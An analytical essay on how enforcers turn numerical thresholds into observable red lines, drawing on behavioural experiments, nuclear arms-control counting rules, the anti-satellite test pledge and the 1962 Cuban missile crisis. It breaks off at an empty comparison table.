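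In the first of two online experiments by Yoeli and colleagues, 501 people in the United States and Canada read five short stories. In one, a government facing peaceful protests executed between one and ten protest leaders, and its allies had to decide whether to impose sanctions. A control group read that the rumours of executions were false. The first death raised support for publicly denouncing the government by 1.48, and each further death raised it by 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The units appear to be standard deviations, because the effects are similar in size for answers on very different scales, such as hours of community service and dollars of compensation.

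In another story, a country attacked a neighbour's island, which had no resources or strategic value and between 1,000 and 10,000 inhabitants. The owner was sure to win if it fought, but at considerable expense and with significant loss of life. The attack raised support for defending the island by 1.06, compared with a control story in which the island did not belong to the country deciding whether to fight. People also took some account of the number of inhabitants. Each additional thousand raised support by 0.04, a statistically significant effect that adds up to 0.36 over the whole range, about a third of the effect of the attack.

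The respondents also thought about deterrence in terms of categories. They expected that if the owner gave up the island, the attacker would be more likely to go after a more valuable territory, and the number of people living on the island made no clear difference. They were only slightly more willing to lend support as the leader of an allied country when more people lived there, and the difference could have been due to chance.

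The need to coordinate may not explain much of this, because each person saw only one number in each story. Someone who reads that a government has executed seven people doesn't know that others read about two, and may find it hard to say how much worse seven is. The range of numbers was also narrow. One execution and ten are both atrocities, but people might react quite differently to ten deaths and 100,000.

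The second experiment, with 578 people, was closer to the prediction about acting with others. A player chose between two dice. One was fair, and the other gave the player's partner a five-in-six chance of losing money, either 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could pay to reduce the bonus of a player who had done this to someone else. Others were the partner and could pay to leave the game.

Among those who faced the unfair die, the size of the loss mattered more to people buying their way out than to people punishing, by 0.35 standard deviations (p-value = .025). Choosing the unfair die did increase punishment, by 0.26. Yoeli and colleagues take this to mean that people punish according to the kind of act and protect themselves according to the amount at stake.

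Another explanation is that people will pay more to avoid losing 50 cents than to avoid losing 25, whatever they think about punishment. Each punisher also acted alone, with nobody to coordinate with, so the result supports the theory only if people carry over habits from situations in which they do need others. A direct test of the model would give two punishers slightly different readings of the same offence and pay them for acting together, but neither experiment did this.

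The 2018 version is a draft in the layout of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the later one is a preprint on Research Square. Their status matters mostly for the experiments, since anyone can check the mathematics. The experiments are reasonable evidence that people think about violations in categories, but weak evidence that they do so because punishment requires others to join in.

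### Does a public finding solve the problem?

The governments in the model have trouble coordinating because neither knows what the other has seen. Suppose instead that a body they both trust collects all the evidence and publishes a single figure, and that they have agreed to punish if it is above 10,000. If the figure is 10,001, each government knows that the other has seen it and will punish, so it punishes too. If the figure is 9,999, neither punishes. The rule now holds for any value of p. A government whose own estimate is only 9,500 will still punish if the published figure is 10,400, because it expects the other to follow the published figure.

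Hoffman and colleagues suggest something like this for the United States and France, which could commit to meeting at the United Nations and reviewing all their estimates together. Their other example is a norm among Harvard students of wearing flip-flops only when the big digital thermometer over Harvard Square shows 95 degrees or more. Everyone sees the same reading, even if it is wrong.

A published figure also gives enforcers more choice about where to set the limit. In the example where punishing was worth an extra unit for every 20,000 deaths, private estimates left only one workable limit, at 20,000. With a published figure, the governments could hold a limit anywhere up to 80,000, the point at which either would punish even if the other did not. But if the figure is below 80,000, both could also ignore it, because each will abstain if it expects the other to. The governments therefore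 still need to agree beforehand how they will respond to a published figure.

Each government must trust the body and also believe that the others will act on its findings. In the worked example, a government will punish after a finding only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the other will treat the finding as decisive. If one government is known to regard the inspectors as biased, their report may be useless even to a government that believes it. An inspectorate that judged whether AI systems were dangerous would need the same shared acceptance.

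In the worked example, the governments could simply tell each other their estimates. Acting together is worth 4 to each of them whether they punish or abstain, so neither has a reason to lie. Real governments often prefer one outcome to the other. One that sells weapons to the regime would prefer that nobody punish it, so it will tend to report a low estimate, and the others, knowing this, discount what it tells them. A joint body helps only if its members cannot also distort the evidence before it reaches the inspectors.

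A plain verdict on whether the regime has crossed the limit leaves governments less to interpret than a numerical range does. If the inspectors report that the regime killed between 9,000 and 12,000 people, each government still has to guess how the others will read the range, which was the original problem. The inspectors will sometimes have to decide a close case, but they can do so without guessing what another set of inspectors will say. The disadvantage is that a bad verdict misleads every government at once, while an error in one government's separate estimate would mislead only that government. A regime near the limit also needs to put pressure on only one institution.

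Even a fully trusted finding that deaths have passed 10,000 helps only those enforcers who want to act together. It does not make the 10,001st death a stronger reason for war than the 9,999th.

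## How can a quantity be turned into an observable act?

An enforcer that gives up on a numerical limit must choose an act to replace it, and the target will look for ways around that act. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) describes four flaws that a target can exploit. A line is arbitrary if it does not stand out from the points on either side, so the target can go slightly over it and argue that nothing important has changed. It is imprecise if the two sides can reasonably disagree about which acts cross it. It is unverifiable if the enforcer cannot reliably detect a crossing, which encourages the target to cross in secret. It is incomplete if the target can respect it and still do most of what the enforcer fears.

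A precise line can still be arbitrary, like the 3.67 percent limit on uranium enrichment in Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers.

In his 2015 thesis, Altman had already treated these flaws as kinds of gray area. He used the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis to argue that a state can gain ground in a crisis by finding and exploiting gaps in the other side's red lines, without convincing anyone that it would fight.

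### Why curing one flaw can worsen another

President Obama's line against an Iranian nuclear weapon was not arbitrary, since having a bomb is different from not having one. But the Carnegie Endowment (2012) pointed out that his administration had never defined "acquisition of a nuclear weapon". The phrase could have meant a finished warhead, or a set of parts that engineers could assemble in a few days. Enriching uranium to 90 percent was a possible "indicator" that Iran was trying to build a weapon. If Washington had made 90 percent the line, inspectors could have checked it and nobody could have argued about its meaning. But Iran could then have stopped at 89 percent, which is hardly less useful in a bomb.

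A line against any nuclear weapons capability would be more complete, but much vaguer. Levite and Dalton's Carnegie Endowment report, *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), found no agreement among specialists on how to tell when a state has reached the threshold of having nuclear weapons. One possible test is enriching uranium above 20 percent, because this has few peaceful uses. Secretary of State Marco Rubio thought Iran had reached the threshold by enriching to 60 percent, while former energy secretary Ernest Moniz asked how close Iran would be to a bomb if it chose to build one. If American officials use different tests, Iran can't be expected to know where the line is.

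The Washington Institute proposed several red lines, one for each of Iran's possible routes to a bomb. This would cover more routes than a single line, but the enforcer would have to make every threat believable, and closely spaced lines can weaken each other.

Precision has risks too. Lebovic warns that an explicit line shows the target how close it can safely come, and may force the enforcer to act mainly to protect its own credibility. A vague line may keep a cautious target further back, but it makes it harder for several enforcers to act together.

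An enforcer can be clear about what it forbids but vague about how it will respond. States often seem to do this when they threaten economic sanctions. In data covering 1971 to 2000, 74 percent of threats were specific about the demand, but only 47 percent were specific about the punishment. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often than the others, though this doesn't prove that precision helps, since states may make their most specific demands when they want something small.

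### Techniques for replacing a quantity

States have used at least seven techniques, each of which leaves something out.

| Technique | Quantity it replaces | Act that others can observe | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit at none | Amount of plutonium separated | Any separation at all | Other routes to a bomb |
| Ban a kind of thing | Number of medium-range missiles | Having or testing one of them | Similar missiles just outside the definition |
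| Use a place or boundary | Size and influence of a military force | Entering or stationing troops | A build-up on the permitted side |
| Let a test stand for a capability | Range or reliability of a weapon | A launch or explosion | Weapons that nobody tests |
| Require or forbid a declaration | Progress towards leaving an agreement | A withdrawal, or the discovery of an undeclared site | Cheating by a state that stays in |
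| Count by rule | Number of warheads on each missile | A flight test of that type | Differences between the real load and the assigned one |
| Appoint a body to decide | Overall degree of compliance | A published finding or formal complaint | Whatever the body cannot see |

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained both a numerical limit and an outright ban. For 15 years, Iran could hold up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, but it could not reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium. If inspectors had found 302 kilograms of uranium, the other governments would have had to decide whether 2 kilograms justified a crisis. In November 2016, inspectors reported that Iran had again exceeded one of the deal's limits, and the agreement carried on. To show a breach of the reprocessing ban, inspectors would only have had to establish that Iran had reprocessed spent fuel.

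The target of a red line may refuse a limit of zero. In the mid-2000s, Western governments wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether. Lebovic recounts that Iran went from a couple of hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to almost 20,000 during about a dozen years of negotiation. The eventual agreement let it run roughly 5,000.

Banning a kind of thing is less demanding, because the country under the ban can keep everything else. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. After both sides had destroyed their stocks, a single missile in that range was a violation, however many other missiles its owner had. Critics feared that the Soviets would hide some of the banned missiles or aim longer-range ones at the same targets. The treaty also still defined the banned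 class by numbers, and it ended in 2019 after a dispute over the range of a Russian cruise missile. The United States said the missile had flown further than 500 kilometres, while Russia said its maximum range was 480.

States do not always defend their boundaries, even though a boundary seems the most natural line. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, provoked a war, and no third party ever fired a shot to defend the victim. He thinks the best deterrent is often a tripwire, a small force that the attacker would have to fight. But sending troops to a disputed island can itself be a provocation. Altman calls Japan's lack of a tripwire on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, a serious vulnerability, and warns that Japan is losing its chance to station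 troops there as China grows stronger.

A line at a boundary does not restrict weapons on the permitted side. The American line against Soviet missiles in Cuba still allowed the Soviet Union to keep missiles at home that could reach the United States.

Tests help when governments disagree about a capability they cannot see. According to War on the Rocks, senior American defence officials said publicly at least four times by 2015 that North Korea could put a nuclear warhead on a missile able to hit American territory. The White House played down these assessments without explaining why. If the United States had drawn a line at that capability, part of its own government would have thought North Korea had already crossed it. A missile launch or nuclear explosion at least gives everyone the same event to respond to, but an enforcer that waits for one may wait too long.

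Declarations give outsiders something to respond to even when the physical danger has hardly changed. North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 did not itself bring the country closer to a bomb. Some American hawks wanted to treat such breaches as the red line because they seemed to reveal bad intentions. But a state can also stay in the treaty, build a large enrichment industry and withdraw later. Lebovic adds that outsiders often exaggerate a threat when a suspect state gives them little information, as the United States did with Iraq in 2002.

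An enforcer can instead require a declaration and treat anything the target leaves out as a violation. Iran admitted to building enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom only after others had found out about them. If a state has to declare every such plant, inspectors still have to find an undeclared one, but they don't have to prove what it was for.

When no simple act can serve as the trigger, the parties can appoint a body and use its finding instead. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran received sanctions relief only after international inspectors confirmed that it had taken the first steps. Restoring the sanctions required no such finding. Any party could complain to the United Nations Security Council, and the sanctions would return unless the Council agreed to stop them, so reluctant governments did not have to be persuaded to punish Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in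 August 2025. The sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the automatic procedure did not ensure that every state would enforce them.

### Counting warheads by missile type

During the Cold War, American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. This mattered because both countries were building missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target. Two identical silos side by side might hold missiles with one warhead and ten.

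SALT II, the arms control treaty that the two governments signed in 1979, replaced this hidden number with a flight test. If either side had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. A similar rule applied to launchers. Each side could have no more than 1,200 launchers for MIRVed ballistic missiles, of which no more than 820 could be for land-based missiles.

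The Soviet RS-20, for example, came in versions with one warhead and with up to ten. If 40 of 300 silos for this missile had held the single-warhead version, all 300 would still have counted towards the limit. The count would have been wrong about those 40, but both sides would have reached the same figure. The Soviets also couldn't get round the limit by secretly replacing a single warhead with ten, because the silo already counted as if they had.

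The first START treaty, signed in 1991, went further by assigning each type of missile a number of warheads. An American Peacekeeper and a Soviet SS-18 (the Western name for the RS-20) each counted as ten towards each side's limit of 6,000. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as only one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. A hundred such bombers with 16 bombs each would therefore have added 100 to the total instead of 1,600. The negotiators accepted this generous rule partly because bombers take hours to reach their targets, which makes them less useful for a surprise attack.

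A counting rule can be inaccurate on purpose. What it overcounts and undercounts also affects what each side builds. START's counting rules, for example, gave both countries a reason to prefer bombers to missiles with many warheads.

The rule depends on each side being able to follow the other's tests, so a line based on a test also needs rules about how the test is conducted. During a flight test, a missile sends its engineers radio signals, known as telemetry, that show how the missile and its warheads are performing. Lebovic notes that American hawks complained in the 1980s about Soviet encryption of these signals and wondered whether the unencrypted ones were false. To address this, START restricted encryption and required the two sides to exchange recordings of the signals.

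Even an accurate count would not have satisfied the critics of SALT II, who warned that the Soviets could double or perhaps triple the capability of their land-based missiles once the treaty's limits expired. The United States never ratified the treaty, though both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits. SALT II counted by type because neither side would have allowed inspections of its missiles in 1979. By 2010, when they signed New START, the two countries had enough experience of inspecting each other's missiles to count the warheads actually loaded on each one.

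### Banning satellite destruction instead of the missile

Weapons that can destroy satellites are hard to ban because many of them also have another purpose. In 2008 the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites with a modified missile-defence interceptor. A ban on every missile capable of hitting a satellite could therefore have covered part of the US missile defences, and governments would have had to agree on how much capability to allow.

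In April 2022 the United States instead pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the Earth's surface or an aircraft and fly straight to their target without first going into orbit. Five months earlier, Russia had used one to destroy an old Soviet satellite, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Several governments and private companies can track such debris themselves, so they do not have to trust an American report that a test has taken place.

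In December 2022, 155 states voted for a United Nations General Assembly resolution calling on every country to make the same commitment. Russia and China were among the nine that voted against, and India was among the nine that abstained. By late 2023, 37 states had made the pledge. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with such missiles, only the United States had joined. Many of the other 36 states gave up little because they had no such missiles to test.

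The pledge addresses the debris from tests, which endangers everyone's satellites, but it leaves a lot open. A country can still fire a missile past a satellite or at an empty point in space, and may learn much of what it needs to know without creating debris. It can also jam a satellite's signals or attack it with another satellite. The pledge does not cover the use of anti-satellite missiles in war. It is not yet a red line, because nobody has said what would happen to a state that broke it, but an enforcer could attach a threat to it without having to define a dangerous missile.

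### The costs of a clear line

A target that knows exactly where a line is can go right up to it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers in five navies. It limited other warships to 10,000 tons each and their guns to eight inches, but did not limit how many a country could build. Most cruisers then in service were much smaller. Over the next decade, the limit became the standard size for new heavy cruisers. All five navies built cruisers at or near it, and some Japanese and Italian ships secretly exceeded it. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their total cruiser tonnage as well.

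A target can go right up to a line defined by an act, just as it can with a numerical limit like the one on cruisers. A state barred from testing a bomb, for example, can still prepare everything it needs for a test. The line hasn't necessarily failed, because the state is still respecting it. When drawing a line, the enforcer should assume that the target will do everything short of crossing it, and ask whether it could accept that.

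A clear line also leaves out information about harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), conventional weapons had killed more than 70,000 people in Syria in the two years to May 2013, roughly the immediate death toll at Nagasaki, without crossing Obama's line on chemical weapons. The Carnegie commentary called the distinction arbitrary and morally questionable. It is certainly a poor measure of suffering, but it isn't arbitrary in Altman and Miller's sense, because chemical weapons stand out from other weapons. An enforcer that wants a line to track harm more closely will usually need a number, and will then face the problems of numerical thresholds.

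Even when a red line is qualitative, the enforcer may still have to judge quantities when deciding whether to act. Lebovic points out that Obama did not specify how much of a chemical weapon Syria would have to use, how certain he would need to be, or how closely the government had to be involved. Obama did suggest a quantity when he spoke of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving around or being used, and that left room to argue that a small attack did not count.

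### Do visible acts distract from the target's aims?

Lebovic argues that tangible indicators distract from a target's aims, based partly on which countries worry Washington. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran and by various measures could pose a greater risk of building a bomb, but they have attracted far less concern. He thinks the obvious explanation is that the United States and its allies have already made up their minds about each country's motives. They then use the technical details to argue for positions they hold for other reasons.

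His other evidence comes from the end of the Cold War, when the Soviets accepted intrusive inspections in the INF Treaty and agreed in START to reduce their land-based missiles. Hawks became less afraid of a Soviet attack, although the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had changed little. The old measures of the nuclear balance lost importance because people had changed their minds about Soviet goals.

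Supporters of the 2015 agreement replied that the case for it did not depend on Iran's intentions. Inspectors would learn more about Iran's programme, which would be smaller and concentrated in fewer places. If Iran later tried to build a bomb, the United States would have more warning and better information about what to attack. Supporters expected that without an agreement, the coalition behind the sanctions would break up, leaving outsiders with less information and few options other than force.

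Lebovic accepts that this may be right if no better agreement was available, but argues that judging what was available still required a view of what Iran would concede. The main limits were also due to expire after 10 to 15 years. If Iran was so determined to have a bomb that strict limits were needed in 2015, supporters had to explain why it would be safe to relax them in 2030. Critics had a problem too, because they feared both that Iran would rush to build a bomb in secret and that it would wait patiently for the limits to expire, which would require Iran to have quite different attitudes to risk.

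His objection is strongest when an enforcer is deciding whether to draw a line and how much it would sacrifice to defend it. It is weaker when the enforcer is choosing where to put the line, because nobody can see a state cross a line defined by its intentions. Visible acts can also be evidence of a state's aims. The Soviet decision to admit inspectors would have hurt a government that planned to cheat, and it helped persuade Americans who had distrusted Soviet promises for decades.

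## What did the line on "offensive weapons" in Cuba achieve?

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending more and more arms and soldiers to Cuba, a Communist-ruled island 90 miles from Florida. In September President Kennedy said that the United States would tolerate defensive weapons there but not offensive ones. In October an American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles that could carry nuclear warheads to American cities, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Khrushchev had sent the missiles despite the line, and Kennedy got them out with a blockade, preparations for an invasion, a promise not to invade if they left, and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. The line probably had more effect on Kennedy, who found it harder to do nothing once he had drawn it.

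### Where to divide the build-up

The build-up came in small steps. American intelligence had been counting about 500 Soviet military technicians in Cuba. Then 1,700 more arrived, followed by another 1,300 within four or five days. On 29 August a U-2 spy plane photographed eight sites for surface-to-air missiles, which shoot down aircraft. Cuba also had at least 16 Soviet MiG fighters, and boats with missiles that could hit a ship 15 miles away. None of this gave the United States much reason to start a war, and one more missile site or fighter would not have changed that.

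In a memorandum of 31 August, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, suggested dividing the weapons in the build-up by the threat they posed to the United States. According to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he thought surface-to-air missiles would strengthen Cuba's defences without adding to the direct threat to the American mainland. Surface-to-surface missiles with nuclear warheads, however, would be a very significant threat that the United States probably could not accept. Three days later Walt Rostow of the State Department told the president that the Soviet deliveries raised the question of "where and how we should draw the line".

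*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) transcribes the meetings of 4 September at which Kennedy's advisers tried to put the line into words. Secretary of State Dean Rusk read out a draft warning against "a significant offensive capability". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara objected that Cuba's MiGs might already count as one, and that the Soviets would keep adding to whatever was there. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon said he didn't know what an offensive weapon was, and that somebody might argue it included tanks.

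Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wanted the warning to name surface-to-surface missiles. He expected the Soviets to send them sooner or later, and thought that warning against them publicly would make this much harder. Rusk preferred general wording. He feared that mentioning such missiles would cause a panic, and he thought a vaguer warning would let the Soviets hold back without losing prestige. McNamara worried about making any threat without a plan. If missiles arrived, officials might not know whether they had nuclear warheads or whether the force was substantial, and Congress could use the president's words to push him into acting.

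An early draft warned that the Soviets were coming close to violating the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 American warning against European intervention in the Americas. Kennedy cut this because people would argue endlessly about what counted as a violation. The doctrine was also meant for countries that forced their way in, and Cuba had invited the Soviets.

The White House released the result that evening. In the text reprinted in Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*, Kennedy confirmed the anti-aircraft missiles, the boats and about 3,500 technicians. He said there was no evidence of an organized combat force from the Soviet bloc, of Soviet bases, or of a breach of the treaty on the American naval base at Guantánamo. He also said there was no evidence of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" or any "other significant offensive capability", whether under Cuban or Soviet control. He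 added, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise."

The part about missiles banned a kind of weapon rather than an amount. But "other significant offensive capability" was still a matter of degree, and the warning that "the gravest issues" would arise didn't commit Kennedy to any particular response.

Kennedy went further on 13 September. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1962), he said that if Cuba became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union", the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself and its allies. A reporter asked when the build-up would stop being defensive, and whether it would take an overt act. Kennedy referred him to the missiles and bases in the earlier statement. Another reporter asked whether Kennedy had set himself a rule. He replied that the government would consult its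 military advisers and judge "whether that point has been reached where an offensive threat does exist". This answer made the line depend again on a judgement of degree, which the ban on missiles had avoided.

The line also helped Kennedy explain why he was not acting yet. Republicans in Congress, including Senator Kenneth Keating, were accusing him of hiding a Soviet missile base. Because he had said which weapons would be intolerable, Kennedy could argue that those already in Cuba did not cross the line. He told reporters on 13 September that nothing so far required or justified an invasion.

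### Two meanings of "offensive"

Washington judged whether a weapon was offensive by what it could do, while Moscow judged by its purpose. A missile that could reach American cities was offensive by the American test, but a Soviet official could call it defensive if its purpose was to stop the United States from invading Cuba. In his speech to the nation on 22 October, *JFK speech Oct 22 1962*, Kennedy quoted a Soviet statement of 11 September that the arms sent to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". He also quoted the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, as telling him four days earlier that Soviet help "pursued solely the purpose" of contributing to Cuba's defence.

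Kennedy understood that missiles could have this purpose. While his advisers were drafting the September statement, he said that Cuba could deter a country as large as the United States in only two ways. The Soviets could threaten to retaliate elsewhere, or Cuba could have a nuclear-armed ground-to-ground missile, which he called "the real deterrent."

American officials applied the test of purpose to their own weapons. On 4 September Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, wanted the government to explain that Soviet and American deployments were not comparable because American measures were mainly defensive. The comparison came up again on the evening of 16 October, the day Kennedy learned of the missiles. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues) records Kennedy saying that the Soviet deployment was as if the United States had suddenly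 put a large number of medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be very dangerous. Bundy replied that the United States had done so.

This ambiguity mattered later, when the two governments argued over which weapons had to leave, but it does not show that Khrushchev misunderstood the line. The Soviet statement of 11 September had also said that the Soviet Union did not need to move weapons to another country for a retaliatory strike, on the grounds that its rockets at home were powerful enough. And in a memoir dictated in 1967, Robert Kennedy recalled that a Soviet embassy official had brought a personal message from Khrushchev promising that no surface-to-surface missiles would go to Cuba under any circumstances. If Kennedy remembered the message correctly, Khrushchev had given his assurance in Washington's own terms.

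### Could Washington see the line being crossed?

People who know what to look for can tell a surface-to-surface missile from an anti-aircraft missile fairly easily, but most of those who saw the missiles in Cuba did not know. Robert Kennedy recalled that agents in Cuba had reported missiles in September, but most of the reports were wrong, some because untrained observers had confused the two kinds. A few turned out to be accurate, including one from a former employee of the Hilton Hotel in Havana, but officials did not think them reliable enough to pass on to the president.

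The photographs were also hard to interpret. When experts showed Robert Kennedy the site near San Cristóbal, it looked to him like a field being cleared for a farm. At the evening meeting on 16 October, Bundy asked how anyone could know the missiles' range, saying that a mistake would be catastrophic. Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, said analysts had compared them with missiles they had watched the Soviets test and with American missiles of similar size. Rusk pointed out that nobody knew of a 65-foot Soviet missile that could fly only 15 miles.

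The anti-aircraft missiles that the United States tolerated in Cuba made the forbidden weapons harder to find. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy on 4 September that the anti-aircraft missiles could shoot down a U-2 once they were working. After two incidents with U-2s, officials restricted the flights. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, these limits and bad weather kept American planes from flying over the island for five weeks, until 14 October. CIA director John McCone was one of the few who saw a connection between the air defences and offensive weapons. He could not understand why the Soviets would defend Cuba so heavily unless they had something there to protect, and on 16 September he warned that they might secretly bring in medium-range missiles.

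The line was clear enough to support a decision in October, but in September the United States could not reliably tell whether the Soviets were respecting it. An enforcer that permits one kind of weapon should consider whether it will still be able to look for the kind it bans.

### Why the line did not stop the missiles

Khrushchev had already decided to send the missiles when Kennedy issued his warning. They were on their way to Cuba by 4 September but had not arrived, according to Naftali and Zelikow. Even the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, did not know about them. On 16 October, Bundy told Kennedy that the Soviets had in all probability made their decision before Kennedy's statements, and Dillon replied that they had not changed it.

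Both were right. Making a state reverse a decision is usually harder than keeping it from making one, so the failure in September is weak evidence about whether a warning in the spring would have worked. But Khrushchev still had time to change his mind, and because the deployment was secret, he could have called the ships back without publicly admitting that he had given way.

Instead, when Khrushchev learned on 5 September that the Americans had found the anti-aircraft missiles, he ordered the Soviet forces to speed up the deliveries before the Americans found out more. On 7 September he approved more nuclear weapons for Cuba, including six bombers with atomic bombs and some short-range Luna rockets with nuclear warheads. These dates come from JFK: The Last Speech, a website whose account relies mainly on Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis.

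The decision of 7 September is better evidence of failure than the original deployment, because Khrushchev made it three days after Kennedy's statement. The evidence is still imperfect, because Kennedy had not named bombers and it was debatable whether a short-range rocket was an "offensive" ground-to-ground missile. Khrushchev may also have wanted the extra weapons because the warning made an American attack seem more likely. According to the website, he now wanted his forces to be ready for a fight, and on 8 September his defence minister signed instructions allowing the commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons against an invasion if Moscow gave the order. If the warning contributed to this, it made the crisis more dangerous.

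At the end of August, Khrushchev apparently expected the United States to accept the missiles once they were in place. Kennedy's statement of 4 September gave him little reason to think otherwise, since it left the American response open. Kennedy made a stronger statement nine days later, but the missiles were already on their way.

Kennedy may have found it easy to promise action because he did not expect to have to take it. On 19 September American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviets would put nuclear weapons in Cuba. Rusk said at the morning meeting on 16 October that none of them had really believed the Soviets would go this far (JFK Library transcript). Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote in his biography of the president that Kennedy had not expected such a risky move in a place like Cuba and had perhaps accepted the experts' judgment too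 readily (passage read aloud at an event, JFK Library 2007).

A government can easily announce a red line that its target seems unlikely to cross. If that forecast is right, the government won't have to enforce the line, and the announcement can calm critics at home. But the government has little reason to work out in advance what it would do if the forecast were wrong. In early September, Kennedy ordered plans for attacks on the anti-aircraft sites, yet on 16 October McNamara complained that nobody had properly considered what would follow an attack on Cuba.

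Robert Kennedy is the main exception. He wanted the September line to mention missiles explicitly because he thought they were coming, so the line was partly a real attempt to stop them.

### How the line weighed on Kennedy

Kennedy secretly recorded his meetings on 16 October. Welch and Blight point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody else in the room knew, except possibly his brother. The others had no reason to perform for the tape, so it is good evidence of how they saw the September statements.

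That evening Kennedy and his advisers disagreed about whether the missiles mattered militarily. Carter reported that the Soviets might soon be able to fire 16 or perhaps 24 of them. Bundy asked how seriously this changed the balance between the two countries, leaving aside the government's public statements. McNamara answered that the military chiefs thought it changed the balance substantially, but his own view was "Not at all." Kennedy seemed to lean towards McNamara's view, remarking that the Soviets could already blow up the United States.

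Kennedy had said in September that he would not allow the missiles. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told the group. But he thought that, once he had promised to act, doing nothing would increase the risks if the Soviets went ahead. The announcement had created the penalty for inaction that an enforcer hopes for, but it had failed to deter the Soviets, and Kennedy spoke of it with regret.

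President Kennedy had reasons to act besides the statements. He worried that the Soviets would add more missiles and air bases and then put pressure on West Berlin. Robert Kennedy imagined Castro threatening to fire missiles if American troops went into Venezuela. Edwin Martin, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, thought the psychological effect of sitting back and letting the Soviets put missiles in Cuba would matter more than the direct threat. That effect would have been a problem even without a public line. Intelligence analysts outside Kennedy's circle of closest advisers also thought that such missiles would materially improve the Soviet position.

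By then the line was no longer Kennedy's alone. On 3 October he approved a joint resolution of Congress declaring that the United States was determined to prevent a foreign-supported military capability in Cuba from endangering its security. McNamara had worried in September that Congress might use a presidential warning in this way, but Kennedy had told reporters he would be glad to have such a resolution.

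The line also affected which responses seemed reasonable. Bundy argued for an air strike on the missiles alone, because the United States would be doing "only what we warned repeatedly and publicly we would have to do". Such a strike would spare the fighters and anti-aircraft missiles that the government had said it did not need to attack. Kennedy agreed that a limited strike would be much easier to explain than a general one. The September statements had committed him to respond, but they also gave him an argument for limiting the response.

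The military chiefs preferred no attack to one so limited, because the remaining planes could strike back at Florida. Robert Kennedy asked what would stop the Soviets from starting again in six months if the United States destroyed the missile sites and told them not to build any more. McNamara said a blockade would have to follow any limited attack.

### A list of items and a line at sea

Kennedy chose to begin with the blockade, which he called a quarantine. In *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962), the proclamation that he signed on 23 October, the words "offensive weapons" were still in the title, but a list now defined them:

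- surface-to-surface missiles
- bomber aircraft
- bombs, and the rockets and guided missiles that aircraft fire at targets below
- warheads for all of these
- the equipment needed to support or operate them
- anything else that the secretary of defense might add

A naval officer searching a ship could recognise a bomber, even though he could not have determined why Moscow was sending it. The list did not remove every difficulty. The boats that Kennedy had tolerated in September carried anti-ship missiles, which could also be called surface-to-surface missiles. The list covered bombs but not fighters, so a MiG could enter Cuba without its bombs, even though McNamara had warned on 16 October that the aircraft in Cuba might drop a few bombs on the East Coast.

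The quarantine also gave the Soviets a new act to perform or avoid. From 24 October, the American navy could stop any ship heading for Cuba, ask what it was carrying and search it. The secretary of defense could ban ships from certain zones. If a ship seemed to be carrying forbidden weapons, the navy would normally tell it to go to another destination of the captain's choice. The navy could seize a ship that refused, but was to use force only in self-defence or if a ship disobeyed after reasonable efforts to communicate.

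Kennedy would have had to start the fighting to remove the missiles already in Cuba. The quarantine solved this problem by leaving a Soviet captain to decide whether to sail on, while an American captain could respond in stages, from a radio message to a shot. JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) records McNamara citing an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through. They did not, and the ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back.

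Supporters of an air strike rightly objected that a blockade would do nothing about the missiles that had already arrived. The line at sea could prevent more deliveries, but Kennedy needed other threats and concessions to get Khrushchev to remove the missiles already in Cuba. An air strike might not have eliminated them all either, since the general in charge of planning it could not promise to destroy every missile.

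### What left Cuba and what stayed

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the weapons that Kennedy called offensive. This settled the dispute over the medium-range missiles, but the two governments had never agreed on what else counted as offensive. They spent the next three weeks arguing about the IL-28, a Soviet bomber that could carry nuclear weapons. The table compares the September statement, the October list and the eventual outcome for five kinds of military force.

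| Force in Cuba | Statement of 4 September | List of 23 October | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
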